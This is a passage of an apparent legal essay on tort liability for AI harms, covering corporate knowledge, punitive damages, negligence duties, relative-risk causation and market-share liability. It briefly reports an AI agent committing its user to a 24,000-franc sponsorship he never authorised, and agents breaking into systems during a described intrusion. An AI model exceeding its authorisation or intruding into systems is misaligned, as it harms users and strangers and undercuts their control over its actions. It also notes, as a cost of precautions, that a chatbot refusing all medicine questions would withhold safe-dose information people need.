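A company has no mind of its own, so the claimant must prove awareness through its people and records. The Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" can include a corporation, but this does not settle whose knowledge counts as the corporation's. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls the general difficulty the problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed to a bad outcome that nobody in particular seems responsible.

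Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice in long conversations. A product manager, who has not seen this finding, knows that a new feature will make conversations much longer. Neither knows that the release is dangerous. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. The court reasoned that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so. Other judges have refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that pieces of innocent knowledge held by several employees do not add up to a guilty state of mind.

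The refusal seems right where the company had no reason to connect the facts, but less so where managers set up teams that could not share safety findings or ignored a system meant to combine them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a claimant would want to know whether the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May reported this, and to whom.

Internal test results are usually the best evidence of awareness, because they concern a particular danger in a particular model. General public warnings are weaker evidence. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, but this does not prove that any of them knew of a fault in a later product. Courts tend to want more specific knowledge. Rapp describes a case in which the defendant knew that a tyre had a hole, but was not reckless because he did not know that the steel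 belts inside had failed. A company's published report on a specific danger in its own model would be far more useful to a claimant than its chief executive's speeches about AI in general.

Ignored staff complaints can show that a company knowingly took a risk rather than overlooked it. The notes to California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* cite *Fenimore v. Regents* (2016), a case about a care facility accused of breaking staffing rules. The court held that a jury could see knowingly breaking the rules to cut costs, and so endangering patients, as different in kind from negligence. A plaintiff could make the same argument about an AI company that repeatedly overruled its safety staff to meet a launch date. A single memo raising concerns is weaker evidence, because a large company receives many warnings, most of them about things that never happen, and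 the accurate one is easy to pick out afterwards.

The same records can help the company by showing that it took precautions. Rapp found that courts are much less likely to find recklessness when a defendant has taken even minimal precautions, and some judges require a complete lack of care. Frontier developers generally test their models and install some safeguards, so this could be the hardest obstacle for claimants. But these precautions should not be decisive if the company knew that a safeguard did not work.

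### Firms that avoid testing

If test results are the best evidence of awareness, a developer might be tempted not to test. The old doctrine of wilful blindness addresses this by treating people as knowing what they deliberately avoided learning. Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes it does not. The US Supreme Court applied a similar idea in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it was a copy. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

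A claimant who alleges recklessness may not need this doctrine, since recklessness requires awareness of a risk rather than knowledge of a fact. A company that cancels a test because it fears the result is already aware that the model may be dangerous. The claimant needs evidence of that fear, such as a message explaining why the test should not go ahead.

Under *R v G* and the Model Penal Code, a company is not reckless if the danger never occurred to anyone there, however careless it was. But judges and juries need not believe a defendant who denies noticing an obvious danger. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about a prisoner attacked by another inmate, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that prison officials actually knew of the danger, but added that they were not free to ignore obvious dangers. The Court also held that a prisoner can be at risk because everyone in the same situation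 is, even if no one has threatened that prisoner in particular.

The Restatement (Third) and the Massachusetts jury instruction go further, because a risk can count if it was merely obvious. Massachusetts juries ask what would have been obvious to a reasonable company. Under the Restatement, the company must at least have known the facts that made the danger obvious, which is hard to prove if it never tested a new kind of model. This is easier to prove if rivals have published reports of the same problem in similar models and the company read them. Otherwise, a developer that didn't look into the risk is likely to face a negligence claim instead.

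### Ford's fuel tank

Because compensation repays only the victims who sue successfully, a company may still profit from a dangerous product. Punitive damages can remove that profit. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that they require malice or recklessness, and that courts typically award them when a defendant has already hurt many people who are unlikely to win lawsuits of their own. (Basing them on catastrophes that have not happened would be a new step.)

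The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and according to evidence at trial, improvements costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld that sum in 1981.

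In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the appeals court held that conscious disregard of the probability of injuring others was enough for punitive damages, rejecting Ford's argument that they required an intention to injure. It did not matter that Ford had never heard of Grimshaw, the injured passenger, when it designed the car. An AI developer's scattered users are in much the same position as Grimshaw, because the developer does not know them when it designs the system.

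*Grimshaw* is of limited help to claimants. California now requires "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. It also requires that an officer, a director or a senior manager who helps set company policy was involved. In *Grimshaw*, the evidence showed that managers knew the crash-test results when they approved the car. If an AI company's test results never left the safety team, even a court willing to treat employees' combined knowledge as the company's might refuse to award punitive damages.

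### How much a court can punish

The US Supreme Court has since held that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. An early case, *BMW v. Gore* (1996), shows how this limit affects cases of diffuse harm. Ira Gore discovered that his new BMW had been repainted before he bought it, which had cut its value by about $4,000. BMW had sold nearly a thousand repainted cars as new across the country, and the jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, roughly $4,000 for each car. Alabama's highest court halved the award, but the Supreme Court held that even $2 million was grossly excessive.

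In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court added a rough numerical limit on punitive damages. The insurer had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell after a fatal road accident, exposing him to a judgment far above his insurance cover. Utah's courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit might be as low as one to one when compensation is substantial. It said higher ratios might be allowed when an especially bad act causes only a small economic loss.

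*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) concerned whose injuries a jury may punish a defendant for. The widow of Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker who had died of lung cancer, sued the cigarette maker in Oregon. Her lawyer asked the jury to think about how many other people like Williams there had been in the state. The jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, because the defendant cannot raise defences against them. A jury may still consider the danger to others when judging how blameworthy the conduct was.

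Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent, "This nuance eludes me." It is hard to see how a juror would treat a company more severely for endangering thousands of people without punishing it for what happened to them. The Oregon Supreme Court later upheld the award again on a point of state law, so Philip Morris gained little from its victory, but the rule still binds other courts.

The invented developer saved $500 million by skipping the fix. Under the two rulings, how much of that it keeps depends largely on how many victims sue. A single successful claimant could receive $1 million in compensation and perhaps $9 million in punitive damages, but no sum based on the other 1,999 injuries. At that rate, 50 successful claimants would cancel out the saving. If the court allowed only a one-to-one ratio, it would take 250, or one in eight of the victims. Rapp doubts that a nine-to-one ratio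 changes how companies behave outside the courtroom, but it could here if enough people sued and each could prove that the update had caused the injury.

Punitive damages are less likely to make a lawsuit worthwhile when the loss is very small. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), decided after *State Farm*, a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of 37 times the compensation for two hotel guests bitten by bedbugs. The hotel knew about the infestation and kept renting out rooms. Each guest received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, which made the case worth bringing. If an AI agent wrongly spends $5 of a user's money, the same ratio would yield about $186.

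## Negligence: the duty owed to strangers

A developer can be negligent without knowing that its product is dangerous, so negligence is easier to prove than recklessness. But the developer must have owed a duty of care to the person who sues, and it doesn't know who most of its users are, let alone which strangers its product might hurt.

### Helen Palsgraf and the railway

American lawyers usually approach this problem through *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. Co.* (1928), a New York Court of Appeals decision. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform when a man with a parcel jumped aboard a moving train. One guard reached out to help him and another pushed him from behind. The parcel, which contained fireworks, fell onto the rails and exploded. The shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform. The scales hit Palsgraf, who sued the railway and won before a jury.

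The railway appealed, and the court dismissed her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that the guard might have been careless towards the man with the parcel. But nothing about a small parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to a woman standing so far away, so he had not been careless towards her. Cardozo held that a claimant must sue for "a wrong personal to her", not a wrong to somebody else. The duty of care covers only people "within the range of apprehension", meaning those a careful person would have realised were at risk.

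Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought the duty exists to protect society as a whole, "not to protect A, B, or C alone". In his view, someone who drives recklessly down Broadway wrongs the public even if he misses every other car, and anyone he hurt could sue if the injury was connected closely enough to his driving to satisfy proximate cause.

Cardozo's opinion might seem to give AI developers a defence. If a tort must wrong someone in particular, a company that carelessly causes a slight rise in the injury rate among millions of people may have wronged nobody. Its carelessness would be what Cardozo, quoting an older textbook, called "negligence in the air".

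His own example of a speeding driver shows why this defence fails. A man who races through a crowded street wrongs the other travellers, even though he doesn't know them, because he can foresee hitting someone. He has to foresee only what kind of person is in danger, not which person. In the same way, the users of the invented AI assistant are an obvious class of people at risk, and the developer owes each of them a duty before anyone is hurt. The size of that class counts against a finding of intent, but it does not rule out a duty of care.

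The disagreement between the two judges matters more to people who never used the product. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), legal scholar Bryan Choi expects some courts to hold that developers owe no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen at the time of release, and others to treat the problem as one of proximate cause. The difference matters because judges rule on duty, sometimes before the claimant has seen any of the company's documents, whereas proximate cause more often goes to a jury. A stranger is therefore likely to do better under Andrews's approach, even where both approaches set much the same limit.

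### How much care is enough

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit appeals case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because its attendant had left 21 hours before the accident. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

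Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He wrote that this depended on the probability *P* that a barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand didn't put any figures into the formula. He reasoned that the harbour was busy and tugs were constantly moving barges, so it was fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours.

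For the invented update, *P* × *L* comes to only $10 per user, but across 200 million users the expected harm is $2 billion. The fix would have cost $500 million, a quarter of that, so the company clearly breached its duty.

The $500 million fix would have protected every user, so a court can compare its total cost with the total harm, or its $2.50 cost per user with the $10 risk to each. The company's lawyers might argue that nobody should have to spend $500 million to protect one claimant from a $10 risk, but it makes no sense to compare the cost of protecting everyone with the risk to one person.

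The formula also leaves some foreseeable victims without compensation. Suppose a simple filter costing $100 million would prevent 1,800 of the 2,000 extra injuries, while the full fix would prevent them all. The full fix would cost another $400 million but prevent only 200 more injuries, valued at $200 million. A developer that installed only the filter would have taken reasonable care, so the 200 people still injured would have no claim in negligence, even if the developer had predicted their injuries exactly.

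Real cases seldom have such exact numbers, and judges usually tell jurors only that the defendant had to take reasonable care. *B* can be especially hard to estimate because it includes any usefulness lost because of the precaution. A chatbot that refuses all questions about medicines will never suggest a fatal dose, but it also won't tell people the safe doses they need to know. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it lets a court count the benefits that a model brings to people other than its developer.

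### The case for negligence and its critics

Most scholars of AI liability have wanted something stricter than negligence, though many of them wrote before the arrival of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. Ramakrishnan offers a "qualified defense" of negligence for these models, and much of his argument is that negligence covers a wide variety of conduct. Product liability normally requires that someone sold or distributed a product. A negligence claim can also arise when a company loses control of a model in its own laboratory, fails to protect it from theft, or entrusts a dangerous but non-defective model to a customer it should have distrusted. Product liability could miss the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, because the model behind most of it was never on sale.

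Choi favours negligence because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems, whereas much regulation focuses on technical features such as the computing power used in training. Under the ordinary standard, an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know the common techniques of the field, though neither would have to adopt the latest research. Following industry practice would not excuse a developer if the whole industry took too little care.

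Choi also suggests that a more lenient standard, based on professional custom, may fit AI better. Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and accept a minority school of thought even if most practitioners disagree with it. A single standard of reasonable care may be hard to define for AI because its methods change quickly and vary between uses. Under a customary standard, experts would have to testify about what AI companies actually do, and obviously unacceptable practices would still lead to liability.

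This would help developers most when they all neglect the same danger. If none of its rivals would have paid for the $500 million fix, the developer of the hypothetical update might escape liability, even though the expected harm was four times the cost of the fix. There are hundreds of thousands of doctors, and they have had generations to learn from their mistakes. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a habit they share may only reflect the commercial pressures they all face.

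Fathom, an AI policy group, instead criticizes courts for deciding what reasonable care required only after someone has been hurt, and for leaving the decision to judges and jurors who are not experts. A jury may have to consider whether a company chose the right safety tests ten years earlier, when the field was young. By then, the technology will have changed so much that other companies may learn little from the verdict. This problem is serious when experts disagree about which of several safeguards worked best, but less so when a company had a reliable forecast of the injuries and an affordable fix. Ramakrishnan himself thinks that liability alone is inadequate, partly because it can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

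### When the victim has lost only money or peace of mind

Hand's formula applies only if the defendant owed a duty, and a defendant usually owes none when carelessness costs a stranger money without injuring anyone or damaging property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client. A lender relied on the report, gave the client credit and lost money. Cardozo, again writing for New York's highest court, held that the accountants owed the lender no duty of care because the two had no contract or similar relationship.

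Courts usually reject negligence claims for purely economic loss because, Choi explains, they see such losses as diffuse, hard to measure and likely to produce claims without limit. This rule is particularly bad for victims of diffuse harm. Suppose an AI agent wrongly spends $5 belonging to each of 10 million people, and a $1 million fix would have prevented it. The expected loss is $50 million, so a reasonable company would pay for the fix. A customer may have a claim for breach of contract, but a stranger who loses $5 usually has no claim in negligence. However, Choi notes that a minority of courts allow claims for economic loss if they can find a clear limit, and that claims over stolen personal data have sometimes succeeded.

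Emotional harm raises a similar difficulty. Unless the victim is also physically injured, American courts recognise a duty only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone watches a close relative die in an accident or is nearly hurt in one. Ramakrishnan cites a New Jersey case in which vegetarians were distressed to learn that a restaurant had served them meat. The court held that the restaurant had no duty to prevent their distress. A child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversations could face the same obstacle.

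Ramakrishnan calls these gaps "remedial black holes" and illustrates them with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking about share prices. If a passer-by buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money, nobody would expect the trader to pay. Existing doctrine treats the careless developer of a fraudulent AI agent like the trader, even though an agent, unlike a parrot, can carry out an elaborate deception.

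The Hugging Face intrusion may fall into one of these gaps. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical model that keeps entering someone's database without destroying any data, forcing the owner to spend a great deal on investigation and security. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy. He argues that negligence covers many kinds of careless conduct but relatively few kinds of harm.

His solution is a new duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. He rejects a general duty to prevent economic or emotional harm as too broad, because it might, for instance, let users sue a developer for withdrawing a chatbot they had become attached to. He argues that the narrower duty is fair because developers create these agents and many have promised governments to guard against such behaviour.

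There is some precedent for a duty to strangers. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had carelessly supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider, even though the outsider had lost only money. The majority stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, of a special risk from this employee's past behaviour. A developer that had found in its own tests that a model deceived people would be in much the same position as the bank. The comparison is weaker for a developer that knew only that AI models in general sometimes deceive.

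Even this duty would not help the 10 million people who each lost $5 through a simple error, because a human who made the same mistake would not have committed a crime or an intentional tort. As an alternative, Ramakrishnan suggests basing the duty on clear expectations of safety. That could cover them, since people expect an agent not to spend money without permission, but courts would have to decide which expectations count.

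### Proving that the developer was careless

AI developers hold most of the evidence of their own carelessness. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of outrageous behaviour, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide, will usually find enough of it to reach a jury. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks. But the expense of gathering evidence may deter some victims from suing and push others to accept low settlements. Expert witnesses may also be hard to find, because many specialists own shares in the developers or depend on them for access to models.

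Negligence law lets a jury infer carelessness from some accidents alone, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless without hearing exactly what went wrong. Ramakrishnan would allow the same inference when an AI model clearly malfunctions. The malfunction could be behaviour that would be seriously unlawful in a human, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. The jury could still decide for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care.

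Claimants who don't need evidence of carelessness may stop looking for it, and the public would then learn less about how AI companies work. Ramakrishnan answers that it is wrong to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everybody else. Claimants also have another reason to investigate: evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenage boy's suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

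A breach is easier to infer from a flagrant malfunction than from a small rise in the error rate. Suppose an update makes a chatbot give wrong medical answers slightly more often, although each answer still sounds plausible. No single answer looks like a malfunction, so a victim would need the company's test results or injury figures to prove a breach.

### Misuse by someone else

Some users cause diffuse harm on purpose. Choi notes that people generally have no duty to stop someone else from causing harm, unless they have a special relationship with that person or have made the danger worse. Judges also exclude some kinds of claim altogether. Under rulings that Ramakrishnan cites, a car dealer need not check whether customers have driving licences, even though some of them will predictably drive badly.

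He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He argues that it would be implausible to hold the developer liable merely because its model made the theft possible. But he rejects the view that the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for misuse. For example, a developer might ignore readily available monitoring tools that would have detected a user's severe distress, and its model might then give that user information about suicide methods.

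A company with 200 million users can be sure that some of them are criminals, so it can hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. Its defense is stronger if the safeguard needed to prevent the misuse would also have obstructed honest users. Suppose a filter would stop 100 attacks a year costing $1 million each, but would also block 50 million legitimate requests worth $5 each. Its burden would be $250 million and its benefit $100 million, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. If a better filter stopped the same attacks but blocked only 5 million legitimate requests, the burden would fall to $25 million, and omitting it would be careless.

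Developers also have a fairly strong defence when someone else has changed the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university should be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but the developer should not be, unless it had reason to distrust the university. Choi agrees that retraining by others makes harm less foreseeable if the model then behaves very differently, but he is much less persuaded by the argument that the AI itself was an independent cause. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible if it should have foreseen the general kind of harm.

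### Dividing the fault

Often the developer, the deployer and the user have all been careless. Yao (*Acting with AI*, 2026) accepts that developers can foresee AI failures in general, but argues that this doesn't settle each party's share of the fault. Yao proposes that courts study the log of an agent's actions to find where it departed from what the user had authorised.

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to contact people but not to agree to a sponsorship, which suggests that more of the fault lies with the agent's design. Yao's method is persuasive for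 a dispute between a user and a developer, but it is less useful to a stranger whose computer is attacked by an agent, because the stranger authorised nothing and may not be able to obtain the agent's log.

In a typical American trial, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and state law determines how those percentages affect damages. Under comparative negligence, the claimant's damages fall in proportion to the claimant's own share. Some states deny compensation to a claimant whose share reaches a threshold, often 50 or 51 per cent, and a few deny it to any claimant who was at all at fault. States also differ on what each defendant owes. Under several liability, a defendant pays only its own share, whereas joint and several liability lets the claimant collect the full amount from any one defendant. Suppose a blameless claimant loses $100,000, and the jury assigns 90 per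 cent of the fault to a penniless user and 10 per cent to a wealthy deployer. The claimant can collect $10,000 from the deployer under several liability and $100,000 under joint and several liability.

A jury cannot assign a share to the AI system, which is not a legal person, but jurors may blame it anyway. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues reported an experiment on where that blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

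The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, the researchers taught them rules for converting percentages of fault into payments, and a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive as the participants entered their percentages.

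Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI in at least one. Participants gave the AI some of the fault in 97 of the 389 verdicts for which they passed the attention check. When they had to reassign the AI's share, in 71 of those 97 verdicts (73 per cent) they did not give all of it to the deployer. The rest went to the user in 31 verdicts, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

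That result looks alarming only if the deployer ought to absorb the AI's entire share. A juror might instead divide the AI's share among the other three parties in proportion to their original shares. One participant first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, proportional scaling would give the victim about 12 per cent, the deployer 47 and the user 41, but the participant assigned them 25, 30 and 45. On a $100,000 loss under comparative negligence, that difference would reduce the victim's compensation from about $88,000 to $75,000. By this more cautious measure, the victim or the user was assigned more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 per cent).

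Learning the rules made little difference. Participants moved only 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9 per cent) across a legal threshold after learning of it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) in a group that did not learn of one. Those who crossed a threshold and explained why mostly gave new reasons about the facts, without mentioning the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent, just enough to make the deployer liable for the full compensation.

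Real jurors hear from lawyers and witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The experiment also did not test how jurors divide fault between a developer and a deployer, because Nguyen and colleagues regard that mainly as a matter for contracts between companies. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between them according to how much each was to blame, but only in discrimination suits over important decisions that an automated system influenced.

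Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect a victim when jurors shift blame from a wealthy company to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift blame to the victim, because that reduces the compensation no matter which defendant pays.

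## Proving causation when harm shows only in statistics

Before a jury can divide the fault for an injury, the claimant has to show that somebody's carelessness caused it. The hypothetical update adds 2,000 injuries a year to the 20,000 that would have happened anyway. Because all 22,000 look alike, the company can detect the harm in its figures, but no victim can tell whether the update caused their own injury.

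### General and specific causation

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a certain kind of injury, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's injury. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* that a claimant in a toxic-substance case has to prove both, although most of the scientific evidence concerns groups.

After a car crash, it is not difficult to show that a crash can cause the injury and that this one did. A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005) gives the example of a passenger with a broken limb. Everyone knows that crashes break bones, and there is usually no other explanation. Diseases are harder because many have several causes, some of them unknown. A few diseases are easier to trace. Asbestosis, for example, occurs only in people who have breathed in asbestos, so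 *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, calls it a "signature disease". Few of the injuries that people blame on AI are like asbestosis, because people killed themselves, ignored dangerous symptoms and lost their savings long before chatbots existed.

Even general causation can be hard to prove. If heavy users of a chatbot have a high suicide rate, the chatbot may be harming them, or unhappy people may be more likely to use it heavily. Most research on toxic substances has the same weakness. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that scientists cannot ethically give people a substance they suspect is harmful, so they usually have to observe people who have already been exposed to it.

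An AI developer could often get better evidence, because software companies commonly release an update to a random group of users first. If the developer in the invented example gave the update to a random half of its users for a year, it could expect about 11,000 injuries in that half and 10,000 in the other. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But the developer would have to find out about the injuries, many of which happen away from the screen.

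### Why the risk has to double

To get from a group to an individual, courts often start with the relative risk, *RR*, which is the injury rate among people exposed to a product divided by the rate among similar people who were not. If 10 unexposed people in every 100,000 suffer an injury and 25 exposed people do, *RR* is 2.5. Of those 25 injuries, 15 are extra, so the chance that the product caused any one of them is 15 in 25, or 60 per cent. In general,

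probability of causation = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

The civil standard of proof, more likely than not, requires a probability above 50 per cent. The formula gives exactly 50 per cent when *RR* is 2, so the claimant must show that the product more than doubled the risk.

The hypothetical update raises the number of injuries from 20,000 to 22,000, a relative risk of 1.1. The probability of causation is 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9 per cent. Each of the 22,000 victims would therefore probably have been injured anyway, so without other evidence all of their claims fail, and the company pays nothing for the $2 billion of harm it has done.

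Suppose the update had raised the total to 50,000, a relative risk of 2.5. Every victim could show a 60 per cent probability of causation, so all 50,000 would win, including the 20,000 whose injuries the update did not cause. The company would pay $50 billion for $30 billion of harm.

This rule gives developers odd incentives. At a relative risk of 2.1, the company would owe $42 billion for 42,000 injuries. A partial fix that cut the relative risk to 1.9 would prevent 4,000 injuries and reduce the damages to zero. This kind of liability would then give the company no financial reason to prevent the other 18,000 injuries its update was still causing.

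Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the doubling rule. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists decisions that rely on it, including one in which a federal appeals court required studies to show a relative risk above 2 before an expert could use them to prove specific causation. A federal judge in New Jersey wrote in 2002 that a relative risk of 2 was not "a password to a finding of causation". The American Law Institute considers a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate" because other evidence can make causation more or less likely in a particular case.

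### Improving on the average

A claimant can raise the probability by ruling out other causes. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease that has a genetic cause in half of all ordinary cases. A claimant without the relevant gene needs a relative risk above only 1.5, because not having the gene rules out half of the competing explanations. For the invented update, a claimant would have to rule out the causes of more than 90 per cent of ordinary injuries. That may be possible for some people, but not if doctors don't know what usually causes the injury.

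Usage records might help more, because a relative risk is an average and a few people can face a much greater danger. Suppose that the update is harmless to 98 per cent of users but multiplies the risk by six for the 4 million who have very long conversations with the assistant. If this group would ordinarily have suffered 400 injuries, it now suffers 2,400. The overall relative risk is still 1.1, but the probability of causation for an injured user in this group is 83 per cent. All 2,400 could win their claims, and the update would have caused 2,000 of their injuries.

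Claimants would need the developer's data to find a pattern of harm among users. Their experts would also have to give good reasons for how they defined the affected group, because with enough data somebody can always find a group that had unusually bad luck. A study of one version of a model may also be weak evidence about the next, just as a study of people who smoke half a pack a day does not establish the risk of smoking two packs.

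### Market share when nobody knows the maker

While pregnant with Judith Sindell, her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Sindell's complaint alleged that the drug later caused her to develop a malignant tumour and precancerous growths. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and decades later no one could tell which one had supplied her mother.

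In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff sued several makers of the drug DES. She relied on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and one of them hit him in the eye. Neither side could prove whose shot it was, so the court made both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. In *Sindell*, the majority of the Supreme Court of California thought it unfair to treat drug companies in the same way, since the company that made the pills might not be among the few Sindell had sued. It instead held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. A company with 30 per cent of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award.

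Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably did not cause the claimant's injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. That is a good answer if the aim is to make each company pay the right amount, but it doesn't address Richardson's point that a tort claim is supposed to connect one defendant with one victim.

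The majority in the New York Court of Appeals went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). It based each company's liability on its share of the national market, even if the company could prove it had not supplied a particular claimant's mother. It saw no reason to release a company because its pills were easier to recognize. It also held that companies should not pay more to make up for absent ones, so some victims would not recover in full. The court called DES a "singular case", and the highest courts of Missouri and Iowa had refused to help DES victims who could not identify the maker.

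Market-share liability would not help the 22,000 people in the invented example, because they know who made the assistant. It might help a business damaged by malicious software if no one could tell which of several AI models a criminal had used to write it. But the DES makers all sold the same drug, so their sales were a fair measure of the danger each had created. AI models have different abilities and safeguards, and one with 5 per cent of the market could be used in half of all attacks. Wisconsin's version of the rule, which divides liability according to the risk each company created, would fit AI better. The New York Court of Appeals rejected that approach for DES because juries would have had to assess scores of companies in each of hundreds of cases. That might be manageable for AI, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

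### Material increase in risk

English judges developed a different exception for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause decades after a person inhales it. A worker exposed to asbestos at several firms could not prove which firm's dust was responsible, since in theory a single fibre could cause the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the worker need only prove that an employer's breach of duty had materially increased the risk. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fairchild reasoning published* notes that the worker could then recover full damages from any such employer.

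In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords held that an employer was liable only in proportion to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, a victim can again recover full damages from one employer, which may then seek contributions from the others.

In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held an employer liable although the probability that it had caused the harm was only about 15 per cent, which would fail under the ordinary rule. Enid Costello had breathed in small amounts of asbestos at the employer's factory and, like everyone else in the area, some from the general atmosphere. The trial judge found that the factory had increased her risk by 18 per cent, a relative risk of 1.18, from which the 15 per cent probability follows. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz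 v Greif*, the Court of Appeal had earlier described an increase in risk as material if it was more than minimal, but had confined the rule to mesothelioma.

If judges applied the same rule to the invented update, all 22,000 injured users could claim in full, and the company would pay $22 billion for $2 billion of harm. Judges are unlikely to extend the rule that far. Nearly all mesothelioma comes from asbestos, so the dispute is about whose asbestos it was. An injury after a conversation with a chatbot may have had other causes, and English law makes causation harder to prove in such cases. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), doctors had carelessly given a premature baby too much oxygen, which can cause blindness. Premature babies can also go blind for several other reasons, and the House of Lords refused to assume that the oxygen had caused the blindness just because it had added to the risk.

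### The loss of a chance

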